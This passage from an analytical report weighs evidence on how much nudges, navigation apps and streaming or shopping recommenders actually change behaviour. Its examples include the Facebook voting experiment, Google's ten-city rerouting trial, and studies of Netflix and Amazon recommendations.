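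How much matching nudges to individuals could add depends on how differently people respond, and it adds nothing if everybody responds best to the same message. Suppose that a reminder makes half of a population 2 percentage points likelier to save energy but annoys the other half, making them 1 point less likely to do so. A comparison with the neighbours has the opposite effect on each half. Sending everybody the same message gains half a point on average, while sending each person the right one gains 2 points, four times as much.

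There is some evidence that people respond differently to nudges. In the trials by Saccardo and colleagues, reminders had less effect on people who had not had a recent flu vaccination, and less in Republican-leaning counties. But knowing who responds weakly to a reminder doesn't provide a message that works better for them. If text messages are free, sending them only to responsive people spares the others annoyance but doesn't produce more vaccinations. The review of health messages based on social norms found no type of message, delivery method or population whose effect clearly differed from the average after correction. A program therefore has little basis for choosing among such messages, though averages across studies could miss differences between individuals.

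A program also has to discover which nudge suits whom. Distinguishing a rate of 17.2 per cent from one of 18.6 per cent with the usual statistical confidence takes nearly 12,000 people per version. A large service can collect that many responses quickly, but they come from many different people, so to choose a nudge for one person the program has to generalise from others who seem similar. It also learns faster from clicks, which arrive within seconds, than from vaccinations, which may come weeks later. This makes hypernudges better suited to raising clicks than to changing most of the behaviour that governments care about.

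This evidence does not show how strong hypernudges are in practice. Mertens and colleagues compared nudges by technique, subject, location, audience, type of experiment and year, but not by whether software adapted them to individuals. The nudge units personalised many of their messages, but they usually simplified the wording or added a reminder as well, so their results do not isolate the effect of personalisation. In 2025 Saccardo and colleagues still listed nudges tailored to people's motivation as a topic for future research.

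A convincing field test would randomly assign people to either the adaptive system or the best single nudge, much as the Wayfair experiment compared personalised recommendations with popular products. Claims that hypernudges are very powerful rest more on how the systems work than on results from such tests.

### From small effects to large numbers

The number of people whose behaviour a nudge changes is, on average, the number exposed multiplied by the change in probability. A nudge that raises the probability of a choice by 1.4 percentage points changes what 14 people in a thousand do, or 14,000 in a million.

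The best-known example is *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012), which included every adult who used Facebook in the United States on 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections. According to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*, 98 per cent of them saw a "social message" at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote. Users could click an "I voted" button, and their friends could see that they had done so. The remaining 2 per cent were the comparison groups, and the researchers used public records to check who had actually voted.

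Live Science's *Facebook Friends Carry Huge Influence on Voter Turnout* reports that the experiment led an estimated 340,000 additional people to vote. According to SciTechDaily, 280,000 of them voted because of what they learned about their friends, which leaves about 60,000 whom the message influenced directly.

| Route of influence | Extra voters | Per person who saw the social message (about 60 million) |
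|---|---|---|
| Direct, from the message | 60,000 | 0.10 percentage points |
| Indirect, through friends | 280,000 | 0.47 percentage points |
| Total | 340,000 | 0.57 percentage points |

These totals imply that the message directly produced one extra voter for every thousand people who saw it, far below the average effect in the nudge units' trials. SciTechDaily compares the experiment with door-to-door canvassing, which can raise turnout by about 8 per cent. If that means 8 percentage points, canvassers would have to visit more than four million people to produce 340,000 votes.

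The indirect effect is larger because each user can influence several people. Facebook users had about 150 friends on average, but only the ten or so closest affected whether they voted. Sixty million users with ten close friends each make 600 million links, so 280,000 extra votes is about one for every 2,100 links. Each link therefore had about half the effect of the message itself, but there were ten times as many links as messages.

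Effects this small are hard to measure, even on Facebook. The comparison groups contained about 1.2 million people. If turnout was near 50 per cent, chance alone would typically move their measured turnout by nearly 0.05 percentage points, about half of the implied direct effect. The indirect effect is also hard to estimate because of the interference described earlier for roads. Nearly everybody saw the message, so most people in the comparison groups had friends who had seen it. Simply comparing the groups misses influence between friends, which the researchers had to estimate separately. The total of 340,000 is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests, though there is no reason to think it is too high rather than too low.

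A second experiment, in 2012, involved 120 million users. Its summary, AAAS's *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015), again emphasises strong social ties.

### How long effects last

Multiplying an effect by the number of people exposed also multiplies any error in measuring the outcome. For every 100,000 people who received the California reminders, the estimates imply 2,800 extra vaccinations at UCLA Health within four weeks, 1,000 across the state in the same period and about 50 after eight weeks. A company that looked only at its own records and applied the first figure to a million customers would claim 28,000 extra vaccinations, nearly all of which would have happened within eight weeks anyway. Facebook's figure does not have this weakness, because people cannot cast their votes weeks after an election.

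Some effects last. Mertens and colleagues describe an experiment by Allcott on 600,000 American households, in which letters comparing a household's energy use with that of similar neighbours cut consumption by 2 per cent on average. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that the effect of such letters fades by 10 to 20 per cent a year after they stop. At that rate, a 2 per cent saving would shrink to between 0.7 and 1.2 per cent five years after the last letter. The effect of a default, such as automatic pension enrolment, can last longer without repetition.

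### Effects that cancel

Nudges can also change many people's behaviour with little effect on the final result. If the 340,000 extra voters had split 52 to 48 between the two main parties, the leading party would have gained a net 13,600 votes, or about 31 in each of the 435 House of Representatives districts if spread evenly. If the message had raised turnout by the same amount but targeted only one party's supporters, it would have affected the result far more.

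Competing systems can also cancel each other out. Suppose two food delivery apps each test a new reminder, and each finds that its reminder wins 10,000 orders from the other app. Both results are correct, because each test compares the reminder with no reminder while the rival changes nothing. If both companies then send reminders to everyone, these gains cancel, and adding the two results would count 20,000 extra orders that do not exist. Effects can instead reinforce each other when several services push in the same direction, for example by encouraging people to stay up and watch one more video. Some effects, such as traffic jams on a side road, appear only when many people follow the same advice.

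### Who changes their behaviour

An average does not show how the effect is distributed. The 2 per cent energy saving could mean that every household used slightly less, or that one household in ten cut its use by a fifth. The two are nearly the same for the electricity grid, but those households would notice the larger cut much more. The distribution matters even more when nudges are repeated. If a thousand people receive ten nudges that each raise uptake by 1 percentage point, about 100 decisions change. That could be 100 people changing one decision each, or ten people changing all ten. A company that looks only at total clicks could not distinguish an app that slightly influences all its users from one that strongly influences a vulnerable few.

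An average effect near zero can also hide strong effects in opposite directions. If a message reaches a million people and makes half of them 5 percentage points more likely to save and the other half 5 points less likely, about 25,000 people start saving and 25,000 don't save who otherwise would have. The total number of savers stays the same, even though the message changed what 50,000 people did.

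Evidence from Saccardo and colleagues suggests that ordinary nudges mostly affect people who already have some intention to act. In their two vaccination trials and in the 123 earlier ones, nudges had smaller effects where few people would have acted without one. A text message can help somebody who means to get vaccinated but keeps forgetting, but it probably won't sway somebody who objects to the vaccine. This limits what reminders and similar light nudges can make people do, even when they reach millions. The limit matters less for a recommender designed to get another click from someone who has already opened the app.

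## How far do navigation apps decide where people drive?

People who open a navigation app have already decided to travel and want directions. Many drivers don't much mind which road they take as long as they arrive on time, so the app only has to influence their choice of road, whereas the reminders in the vaccination trials had to get people to do something they might have put off. If software can steer large numbers of people, it should be able to do so when they are choosing a route.

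### From road map to suggested route

A route planner represents the road network as a graph, a set of points joined by links. In Google's version, each point is a stretch of road, called a segment, and each link is a permitted turn into the next segment. Every segment has a weight, which in the simplest planner is the predicted time to drive along it. A search algorithm finds the route whose segments have the lowest total weight. The classic one, Dijkstra's algorithm, works outwards from the start, always extending the partial route with the lowest total it has found, until it reaches the destination.

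For example, a route through a town centre might have three segments that take 4, 9 and 5 minutes, 18 in total, while the ring road takes 19, so the app lists the centre first. If the prediction for the middle segment rises from 9 to 12 minutes, the centre route takes 21 minutes, and the app now lists the ring road first for everybody who asks. Google Maps bases its predictions on sources that include live information from users and historical data from governments (Wang, 2026, *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic*).

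How the app presents routes also matters. Samson and Sumi (2019) report in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers* that most apps offer several routes and preselect the fastest, while Waze starts giving directions at once and leaves the driver to look for alternatives. Either way, a driver who does nothing gets the route the company chose. That route is a default, one of the types of nudge that held up best in the meta-analyses.

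Navigation companies could optimise routes for something other than travel time. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study of scenic, safe and simple routes. Scenic and safe routes were more complicated, and safe routes also took traffic away from areas with more accidents or crime. Simple routes, which have few junctions and turns, put more traffic on highways. Cars that avoid one area have to go through another, so whoever decides what to optimise for also affects which residents live with the traffic.

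### Learning what drivers prefer

Drivers do not always want the fastest route. Google's engineers at first dealt with this by hand, adding penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The company's researchers later estimated the penalties from people's behaviour, using inverse reinforcement learning. This method reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to behave from the rewards it receives. It starts from observed behaviour and works out which rewards, or in this case penalties, would explain it.

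Suppose that a farm track gets drivers from a village to a town in 20 minutes and the main road takes 22, yet 70 per cent of them take the main road. A common assumption is that people are exponentially less likely to choose a route as its cost rises. With two routes, this gives:

P(track) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(cost of track − cost of main road))

If the formula counts only travel time, it predicts that 88 per cent of drivers will take the track. To match the observed 30 per cent, the program adds a penalty of about 2.85 minutes to the track, which makes it count as about 0.85 minutes slower than the main road. If the program applies the penalty to all unpaved roads, it also changes the suggestions for trips elsewhere.

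The real program does this for the whole network at once. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a model with 360 million adjustable numbers, nearly all of them corrections for individual links in the graph. Google's researchers trained it on 110 million trips. The program repeatedly compares how often its routes use each part of the network with how often drivers do, and adjusts these numbers to narrow the gap. In Nottingham, Google's map treated a road as private because of a gate that always stands open. The program learned from people's trips to send drivers along that road.

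The researchers report a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in "route quality", the share of trips on which the program's best route exactly matches the driver's. The 16 per cent is for cars. Worldwide, the fastest route matched the driver's on 38.9 per cent of car trips, the version with penalties set by hand on 42.8 per cent, and the new method on 49.6 per cent, a gain of about seven percentage points over the hand-set penalties. The 24 per cent is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, where matches in the nine test cities rose from about 45 to 56 per cent. The new method's best route still differs from the driver's on about half of car trips, though often only slightly. On average, 72 per cent of all the segments in either route were in both.

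A match is also weaker evidence of drivers' preferences than it seems, because the trips came from people using turn-by-turn directions, who had already seen a suggestion from the app. A program that learns from these trips partly learns which routes the app used to recommend, much like the film recommenders that Chaney and colleagues simulated. The half of trips that didn't match also doesn't show how often drivers ignored the app. The researchers used average travel times, so their program could choose a different route from the one the app had shown the driver that day.

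The published method uses the same road-segment weights for every driver, and Google can calculate and store them in advance. The researchers mention personalisation as a possible next step. Without it, this kind of route guidance is some way from a full hypernudge, although it does respond to the driver's behaviour by soon offering a new route when the driver ignores a turn.

### How often drivers follow the advice

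Samson and Sumi recorded 65 trips by 17 drivers, mostly in the Philippines and Japan, using a camera in the car and a recording of the phone's screen. The drivers kept to the recommended route the whole way on only 12 of those trips.

The 18 per cent figure may understate how much drivers followed the app, because a trip with one unplanned turn counts the same as a trip on which the driver ignored the app altogether. The sample was also small, most of the drivers were under 31, and the researchers asked most of them to think aloud, which may have made them question the directions more than usual.

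Drivers said they left the recommended route when it used roads they did not know, when the app seemed to lack local information, when a road looked unsuitable for driving, or when earlier trips had not gone as the app predicted. On daily commutes they mostly didn't follow the recommendations, though they left the app running. They were more willing to accept a recommended route when the trip was urgent.

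Larger GPS datasets cover more people but don't record which routes the app recommended. Samson and Sumi describe a study in which Fujino and colleagues analysed four years of car movements in part of Kyoto and found that drivers strayed from the recommended routes at junctions with poor signs and near tourist areas. The researchers did not know where the drivers meant to go or whether they had been following directions. Surveys can record what people say they prefer, but not how they drive. In one by Pfleging and colleagues, people said that speed mattered most to them, but when they had to pick a route home on a mock-up of a navigation screen, 49 per cent chose the most fuel-efficient one and 18 per cent the fastest.

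How often drivers follow an app's recommendations doesn't by itself show how much the app influences their routes, because some would have taken the same route without it. The app probably has the most influence on unfamiliar trips and when something unexpected happens on a familiar one, because drivers then have the least knowledge of their own to weigh against its advice.

### What is best for each driver and best for everyone

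Most navigation apps try to find a good route for each user. But if all drivers take the route that is best for themselves, total travel time can be longer than necessary. The standard example has two roads between the same two places. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them do and 60 if all of them do.

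A driver who only wants to arrive early will take the narrow road, since it never takes longer than the wide one. Everybody reasons the same way, and everybody takes 60 minutes. Now let x be the share on the narrow road. The average time is:

average = 60 × (1 − x) + 60x × x = 60 × (1 − x + x²)

The average travel time is lowest when x is one half. Half the drivers then take 60 minutes and half take 30, so the average is 45 minutes and nobody is slower than before. Transport researchers call the first outcome, with its average of 60 minutes, the user optimum and the second the system optimum. They call the ratio of the two averages the price of anarchy, which here is 60 ÷ 45, or about 1.33.

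The waste comes from delays that drivers impose on one another. A driver who joins the narrow road spends 60x minutes on it and slows every other driver there slightly, adding another 60x minutes in total. Drivers who choose for themselves consider only their own time. If they also counted the delay to others, they would treat the narrow road as taking 120x minutes and would stop joining it once x reached one half.

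Two features of the example matter for real apps. First, the earliest diversions save the most time. Moving 2 per cent of drivers off the full narrow road cuts the average journey by 1.2 minutes, while the last 2 per cent, which takes the narrow road's share from 52 to 50 per cent, saves less than two seconds. Second, the even split is unstable, because any driver on the wide road could save nearly 30 minutes by switching. Suppose that 20 per cent of drivers use an app that sends them all to the wide road for the common good. The average falls to 50.4 minutes, but the app's customers take 60 minutes while everyone else takes 48. A company would probably struggle to keep customers that way.

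Drivers with better information can still choose routes that make every trip slower. In an example by the mathematician Dietrich Braess, six cars have two routes to choose from, and when three take each route, every trip takes 83 minutes. A short new link then lets drivers combine the quickest parts of both routes, and those parts become congested. Once no driver can gain by changing route, a state called the user optimum, every trip takes 92 minutes. Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, simulated a more realistic version in which drivers chose routes using information like that in modern apps. The paradox still occurred at some traffic densities, where the information helped drivers reach a user optimum with longer trips than they would have had without the link.

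The potential gain for real cities is less clear. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González modelled a central routing scheme that gave varying weight to the social good. They found that a moderate weight was enough for significant savings. *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the savings in that research at 15 to 30 per cent of the time lost to congestion, which is a smaller percentage of total travel time.

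Such estimates depend on drivers following the recommendations they are given. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (Bang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) proposes a program that predicts how likely each driver is to accept a suggestion, then chooses suggestions so that the expected traffic comes close to the system optimum. For example, to put 100 more cars on a side road when half of drivers are expected to agree, it would suggest that road to 200 of them. In simulations on a grid of 16 junctions, this saved considerable time. It also changes the purpose of a recommendation, because some drivers would receive one mainly to make up for others who were expected to refuse.

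### Google's ten-city experiment

In 2024 Pappalardo and colleagues found no controlled studies of navigation on real roads. Researchers at Google and academic colleagues published one in *Nature Cities* in June 2026. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) is Google's account of that study.

The researchers chose about 100 regularly congested road segments in each of ten large American cities. For six months they switched between two versions of Google Maps over consecutive days. On control days the app worked as usual. On treatment days it added a penalty to the chosen segments when calculating routes, which moved trips to another route if one had a similar travel time and similar types of road. In the earlier example, adding two minutes to the middle of the town centre would raise the estimate for that route from 18 minutes to 20 and make the 19-minute ring road the first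 suggestion. The driver would lose a minute by the app's own estimate, and the drivers still in the centre would save a little time.

Each version applied to a whole city at a time, because drivers affect one another's trips, which would have distorted a comparison of individual trips. *Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) calls this alternating design a switchback and describes it as one of the most popular ways to deal with such interference.

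| Measure | Treatment days compared with control days |
|---|---|
| Trips with a changed recommendation | Under 2% of observed trips |
| Speed on the targeted segments | About 2% higher |
| Fuel consumption rate on the targeted segments | 0.5 to 1.0% lower |
| Speed on all affected segments, including those that received the diverted cars | About 0.35% higher, or 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks |

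The speed and fuel figures are medians from a statistical model that estimated effects for each city and hour, using data from the others to refine each estimate. The last row is the most important because the gain on the targeted segments could have come from moving traffic onto other streets and slowing them. The smaller gain across all affected roads suggests that the diversions did more good than harm overall.

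The effects are tiny for any one person. At 0.5 per cent higher speed, a 30-minute trip takes about nine seconds less. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), which quotes a report by the news site SFGate, says the effect was biggest in cities such as Los Angeles where the researchers targeted highways, and that speeds there rose by about 4.6 per cent. The two estimates of the climate benefit differ, but both are small for cities with millions of cars. Arora and Kreidieh describe potential savings of thousands of tons of carbon dioxide equivalent per city per year, while SFGate gives about 1,000 metric tons a year, roughly the emissions of 200 vehicles.

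Still, this is unusually good evidence of steering. Google changed its objective slightly, drivers moved in the intended direction, and the researchers could compare the results with those of the ordinary app in the same cities. The experiment also shows that a platform can steer people toward a collective goal without persuading them of it, by changing which route comes first. In the terms of Hardt and colleagues, the result is only a lower bound on what Google could do, because the researchers deliberately kept the diversions small.

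The experiment is weaker evidence of what would happen if Google made the change permanent. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author who directs a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that a bigger improvement would encourage more people to drive until the roads filled up again, which transport researchers call induced demand. The experiment could not detect this well, because people decide whether to drive to work based on weeks of experience, and anyone attracted by slightly faster roads would probably have driven on treatment and control days alike.

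Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the cities or the rerouted drivers about the experiment. Drivers would normally assume that the first route is the best one for them, but on treatment days, for a small share of trips, it was not. The harm was small, since the alternative routes took a similar time, and many companies test changes on users without asking. Telling drivers which suggestions served the common good might also have led some to pick another route, which would have spoiled the experiment.

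The case for telling the cities seems stronger, because people living beside the roads that took the extra cars could not refuse them the way a driver can refuse a suggested route. In Atlanta, the changes moved traffic from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the region. A public authority doing the same with signs or tolls would usually have to answer to the residents. Arora and Kreidieh stress that people who don't use the app also benefited, which is true of average speeds but doesn't settle who should decide where traffic goes.

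### What happens as more drivers use the apps

The ten-city experiment compared two versions of an app that many drivers already used, so researchers still need simulations to estimate what a city would be like if fewer drivers, or all of them, used it.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, simulated traffic on 45,000 road segments in Salt Lake City for a day in December 2020, using location data from Google users and vehicle counts from the city's sensors. For each hour, they randomly selected as many vehicles as there were requests to Google Maps and gave each the fastest route for the simulated traffic. On average, these drivers saved 6.5 per cent of their travel time and 1.7 per cent of their carbon dioxide emissions. Among drivers whose route changed, the savings were 12.5 and 3.4 per cent.

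The ratio between these averages implies that the app changed the route of only about half of the drivers it advised. The other half were already on the route it would have suggested. Some of them may already have been following an app, because the researchers took the original routes from real trips. In that case, the simulation understates the effect that navigation apps already had on routes.

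The savings apply only to the drivers who got directions. Arora and colleagues did not report what happened to the rest, so the figures do not show whether the city as a whole gained. Traffic was also lighter than usual because of the pandemic. The researchers expected larger savings in normal congestion. That is plausible for an individual driver, but drivers also delay one another most in heavy traffic. The simulated trip times were off by about 25 per cent at peak hours, several times the size of the estimated savings, though some of that error should cancel out because both scenarios share it.

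Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, simulated morning peak traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. They based the trips on GPS data and took routes from six services, including Google Maps, Bing Maps and three versions of TomTom. They raised the share of drivers using a service from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten percentage points, and ran each case ten times with different drivers as users. The remaining drivers followed the simulator's fastest route with some random error, to represent people who know their city imperfectly.

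The researchers measured carbon dioxide and what they call route diversity, the number of road segments that at least one vehicle used. The table gives their results for heavy traffic.

| City | Segments in use at full adoption, compared with none | Carbon dioxide per vehicle as adoption rises | Share of carbon dioxide on major roads, from no adoption to full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12 to 14% fewer | Falls until 70 to 80% adoption, after which the benefit shrinks | 18% to 36% |
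| Milan | 4 to 7% fewer | 19 to 22% lower at full adoption with Google Maps and TomTom. With Bing and Mapbox, about 12% lower at 60 to 70% adoption, after which the benefit shrinks | 10% to 26% |
| Rome | 10 to 14% fewer | Lowest at 20 to 70% adoption, depending on the service. At high adoption, four of the six services raise it above the starting level, by 0.5 to 9.1% | 26% to 34% |

At low adoption, the apps spread drivers out slightly, raising route diversity by up to about 1 per cent. Once adoption passed a threshold between 25 and 50 per cent, users increasingly shared the same roads, mostly highways and main arteries, which make up only about 6 per cent of the network. In Florence, the apps favoured an artery with spare capacity, and emissions fell until it filled up. In Rome, they favoured roads that were already busy. The same software could therefore help a city at 40 per cent adoption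 and harm it at 100, which is relevant to whether scale alone can change what a system does.

TomTom's eco-routing, which accounts for fuel as well as time, followed much the same pattern as the ordinary services. A route that saves fuel for one car can increase a city's total fuel use if too many others take it. Shi and colleagues, however, modelled eco-routing across six American cities and found that it does reduce total emissions. They also found that the reduction is already inefficient in some of the cities, given the extra travel time, and would become so in others as their populations grow.

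An important reason to doubt the reversals in Rome is that Cornacchia and colleagues asked the services for routes on future dates, so the recommendations reflected typical traffic and could not respond to the simulated jams. A live service would detect the slowdown on the main roads and send later drivers another way. The result therefore probably overstates how much drivers would crowd onto the same roads. The general tendency could perhaps remain with live information, because if a thousand drivers learn at the same moment that one road is clear, they may all take it and congest it.

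An experiment with AI agents instead of drivers shows how traffic advice can worsen congestion. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents chose between two roads over many rounds. With plain numerical traffic reports, their average travel times settled at about 70 to 74 minutes. When the researchers switched to a message that contained a warning, no agent took the road the message favoured, and the average rose to 100 minutes. When they switched back, 96 to 100 per cent of the agents moved to the road that had been nearly empty and jammed it instead. People who got the warning did take the less crowded road. Human drivers respond to the same advice in different ways, which helps spread traffic across a road network.

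### Traffic on small roads

The simulated concentration of traffic on main roads seems to contradict the usual complaint that navigation apps fill quiet streets with through traffic. The best-known case is Leonia, a New Jersey borough beside the approach to the George Washington Bridge. In January 2018 it closed about 60 side streets to most non-residents at rush hour, because commuters were using them to avoid the queue for the bridge and officials blamed the apps.

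Leonia's officials had no say in what the apps optimised for, so they changed the road network. Once an app's map marks a street as closed, the app cannot route drivers along it, however fast that route would be. Town planners have long used street design to discourage through traffic, and Planetizen (2018) quotes the journalist Alexis Madrigal's argument that the apps were destroying this "nudging infrastructure". A driver who once stayed on the main road because the side streets looked slow and confusing could now follow directions through them.

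It's hard to say how much of Leonia's traffic the apps caused. A queue for a bridge gives commuters a good reason to look for shortcuts, and some would have found them without an app. The effect of an app is clearer in a Scottish case from September 2026, when Google Maps wrongly showed the A9, a main road through Perthshire, as closed and sent drivers down a single-track country road. According to *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026), the traffic paralysed three villages for a whole weekend, and some residents could not leave their homes. Most of those drivers would presumably have stayed on the A9 without the false closure, since there was no real obstruction to avoid.

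Such cases can be consistent with the Italian simulations, which used typical traffic on an ordinary morning, when the fastest route usually follows big roads. Drivers end up on village lanes when a main road is blocked or an app wrongly shows it as blocked, and the simulations left out such incidents. Citywide averages also hide the effects on places like Leonia, because a few hundred extra cars matter far more on a residential street than on a highway.

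### Does following directions weaken the sense of direction?

To reject a bad route, drivers need to know a better one. If they lose that knowledge by relying on a navigation app, the app's suggestions become harder to avoid, even though they can still take any road.

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers aged 19 to 35 in Montreal. They interviewed the drivers to estimate how many hours each had used GPS directions in their lives. The drivers then looked for objects in virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and trees.

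People can solve these mazes by learning where the objects lie in relation to several landmarks, which depends on a part of the brain called the hippocampus, or by memorising a response, such as turning left on seeing the pyramids. To tell the two apart, the researchers let people learn one maze and then showed them its paths in new pairings. People who had learned the layout could still find the objects, but those who relied on turning left at the pyramids would now take the wrong path.

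Drivers with more lifetime GPS experience had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. GPS may weaken spatial memory, or people who get lost easily may be more likely to buy a GPS. Dahmani and Bohbot argue for the first explanation. They found that feeling they had a poor sense of direction was not the reason heavy users relied more on GPS. And when 13 of the drivers came back about three years later, spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used GPS more in the meantime.

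Neither argument is very strong. People's ratings of their own sense of direction are an imperfect measure of it. The follow-up was so small that a correlation had to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so any that did was likely to look large, as in the small nudge trials. The researchers also compared 11 measures of performance across the two mazes with several measures of GPS use, which makes it more likely that some correlations arose by chance. They resampled each correlation separately, which does not correct for this, although they write that it does. Other changes in people's lives over the three years could also have affected the results. Somebody who took a job with a lot of driving in unfamiliar places, or who slept badly after having a child, might have used GPS more and done worse in a maze for unrelated reasons.

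There is better evidence for the narrower claim that people learn less about a route when they travel it with GPS. Dahmani and Bohbot cite several earlier studies that found this when comparing GPS users with people who used a map, had no aid, or had followed a guide along the route beforehand. Someone who has driven to a friend's house ten times with the app may still not know the way. A few trips without directions might fix that, and failing to learn one route does not show that the general ability to navigate has declined.

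To test this directly, researchers could ask a random half of regular navigation app users to drive without directions for a year, then put everyone through the same mazes. The participants should include older drivers, because a sample of people under 36 cannot show whether these habits matter more or less at an age when spatial memory is already weakening.

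## How much do shopping and streaming recommenders change what people buy and watch?

Netflix attributes about 80 per cent of its viewing to recommendations. That figure seems to date from a 2015 article by Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, but Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, apply it to the 97 billion hours subscribers watched in the first half of 2026. In their own analysis, they count titles on the homepage as recommendations unless the subscriber has already started them. By that definition, someone who opens the app to watch a particular new film and finds it in the first row has followed a recommendation.

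The 80 per cent, like the kettle shop's 60 per cent, doesn't show what people would have chosen without recommendations. Researchers have estimated this for Netflix and several shops, and found effects much smaller than the share of activity that passes through recommendations.

### Netflix with a different recommender

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated what would happen if Netflix replaced its current recommender with a simpler one. They fitted a model to the viewing of about two million American subscribers over five weeks in early 2025. For each subscriber, day and title, the model calculates:

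appeal = (viewer vector · title vector) + bonus if the title is recommended + a random term

The first part represents taste, much as in matrix factorisation, except that the program computes a viewer's vector from what they have already watched. The bonus depends on the title and on where it appears on the page. The viewer plays the most appealing title, or nothing if doing something else appeals more.

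The effect of a recommendation is hard to estimate because Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably like them anyway. To estimate it, Zielnicki and colleagues used a model that relies on random variation in the recommender, which sometimes gives similar viewers different titles. They tested the model in an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which Netflix showed certain kinds of titles more often and others less. The model predicted fairly well which titles people switched to, with a correlation of 0.86 between its predictions and the results.

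They then simulated how three replacements would affect engagement, meaning the chance that a subscriber plays anything on a given day. Engagement fell by 4 per cent with a basic version of matrix factorisation, the method Netflix used about ten years earlier. It fell by 12 per cent when everybody saw the most popular titles, and by 16 per cent when the titles were random.

These numbers are compatible with the 80 per cent, which describes where people found what they watched. The 12 per cent is how many fewer people would watch anything if Netflix showed everyone the same popular titles instead. For example, if 1,000 subscribers play something on a given evening, 800 of them from the homepage, about 880 would still play something after the change. Some would pick a hit from the new list and others would search for a title they had in mind.

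Neither figure measures how much people would watch on Netflix without recommendations. The 80 per cent figure involves no comparison, and every simulation fills the homepage with as many titles as before and keeps the row for continuing a half-finished series. Even a random selection of dozens of titles will often contain something a viewer likes. An empty homepage might therefore reduce viewing by more than 16 per cent, though people would presumably search more. Zielnicki and colleagues add that subscribers would probably come to trust a worse recommender less, which would make the losses larger than their estimates.

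Recommendations have more influence over which title people play than over whether they play anything. In the model, putting a title on the average subscriber's homepage roughly triples the chance that they play it. But Netflix doesn't pick subscribers at random, so Zielnicki and colleagues also compared people who got a recommendation for a title with average subscribers who did not. About 51 per cent of the difference in their chances of playing it arose because the first group was already more likely to watch it. The recommendation caused the rest, with 7 per cent coming from the boost it would give any subscriber and 42 per cent from the extra boost among the people Netflix had picked.

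That split depends on the model's simplifying assumption that a title gets the same bonus for every viewer. The formula therefore makes people who already like a type of film respond more strongly, whether or not they do in reality. All the researchers worked for Netflix as employees or contractors, and outsiders don't have the data to repeat the analysis.

A randomised experiment at Netflix also measured the effect of improving the recommender. For 60 days in early 2025, Aridor and colleagues compared subscribers whose recommender was updated as engineers improved it with subscribers who kept the version from the start of the experiment. More than 8.5 million people took part. The improvements raised viewing time by 0.37 per cent and the number of days with at least one play by 0.21 per cent. These gains are small, but they came from only two months of work, and the second is about a twentieth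 of the 4 per cent estimated with the model for all the progress since matrix factorisation.

### Sudden surges of visitors on Amazon

A customer looking at winter gloves on Amazon clicks on a recommended hat. The recommendation may have given the customer the idea, or the customer may have already wanted a hat and would have searched for one next. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, call the second kind of click a convenience click. Without access to Amazon's systems, they estimated how common these clicks are by finding days when many people suddenly visited one product but not the products recommended beside it.

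They used nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people who had agreed to share their history through a browser toolbar. Amazon's web addresses contained a code that showed whether a visitor had come from a search or a recommendation. The analysis had four steps:

1. **Find the surges.** A product qualified if its visits on one day were at least five times its usual number, five times the previous day's and five times the average of the week before. This produced 4,774 surges.
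2. **Remove surges that also raised demand for the recommended products.** When the writer George Saunders appeared on television, for example, viewers may have wanted several of his books, so a click from one to another might have been a convenience click. The researchers dropped a surge if direct visits to any recommended product had varied by more than 30 per cent of the surge's size. About 4,300 surges remained.
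3. **Divide the extra clicks by the extra visits.** Say a surge brings 1,000 extra visitors, who make 30 extra clicks on recommendations. Because direct visits to the recommended products barely changed, these visitors were probably not looking for them already. The recommendations therefore caused the clicks, at a rate of 3 per cent, which is close to the average that the researchers found.
4. **Apply that rate to ordinary days.** If the product had 100 visits and 12 recommendation clicks in the week before, the recommendations caused about three of the 12 clicks, or 25 per cent.

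Across all the surges, recommendations also caused about 25 per cent of the visits that came through them. Roughly 30 per cent of visits to Amazon's product pages came through recommendations of some kind, so if the same fraction applies to all of them, recommendations caused about 8 per cent of visits. In a randomised experiment described by Sharma and colleagues, Belluf and colleagues showed recommendations to some of the 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site for a month and hid them from the rest. Users who saw recommendations viewed 5 to 9 per cent more pages, which is similar to the Amazon estimate.

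Sharma and colleagues consider 25 per cent an upper limit. The calculation assumes that surge visitors and ordinary visitors respond to recommendations at the same rate, although some ordinary visitors would have found the recommended product anyway. The figure may also be too high because customers would get used to searching more if Amazon removed every recommendation.

The estimate could also be too low. The researchers selected recommended products with steady direct traffic, which tended to be less popular products that people are less likely to click on. A surge may also bring curious people who look at one product and leave, although the researchers found that more of the surge visitors than usual had a strong interest in the type of product they were visiting.

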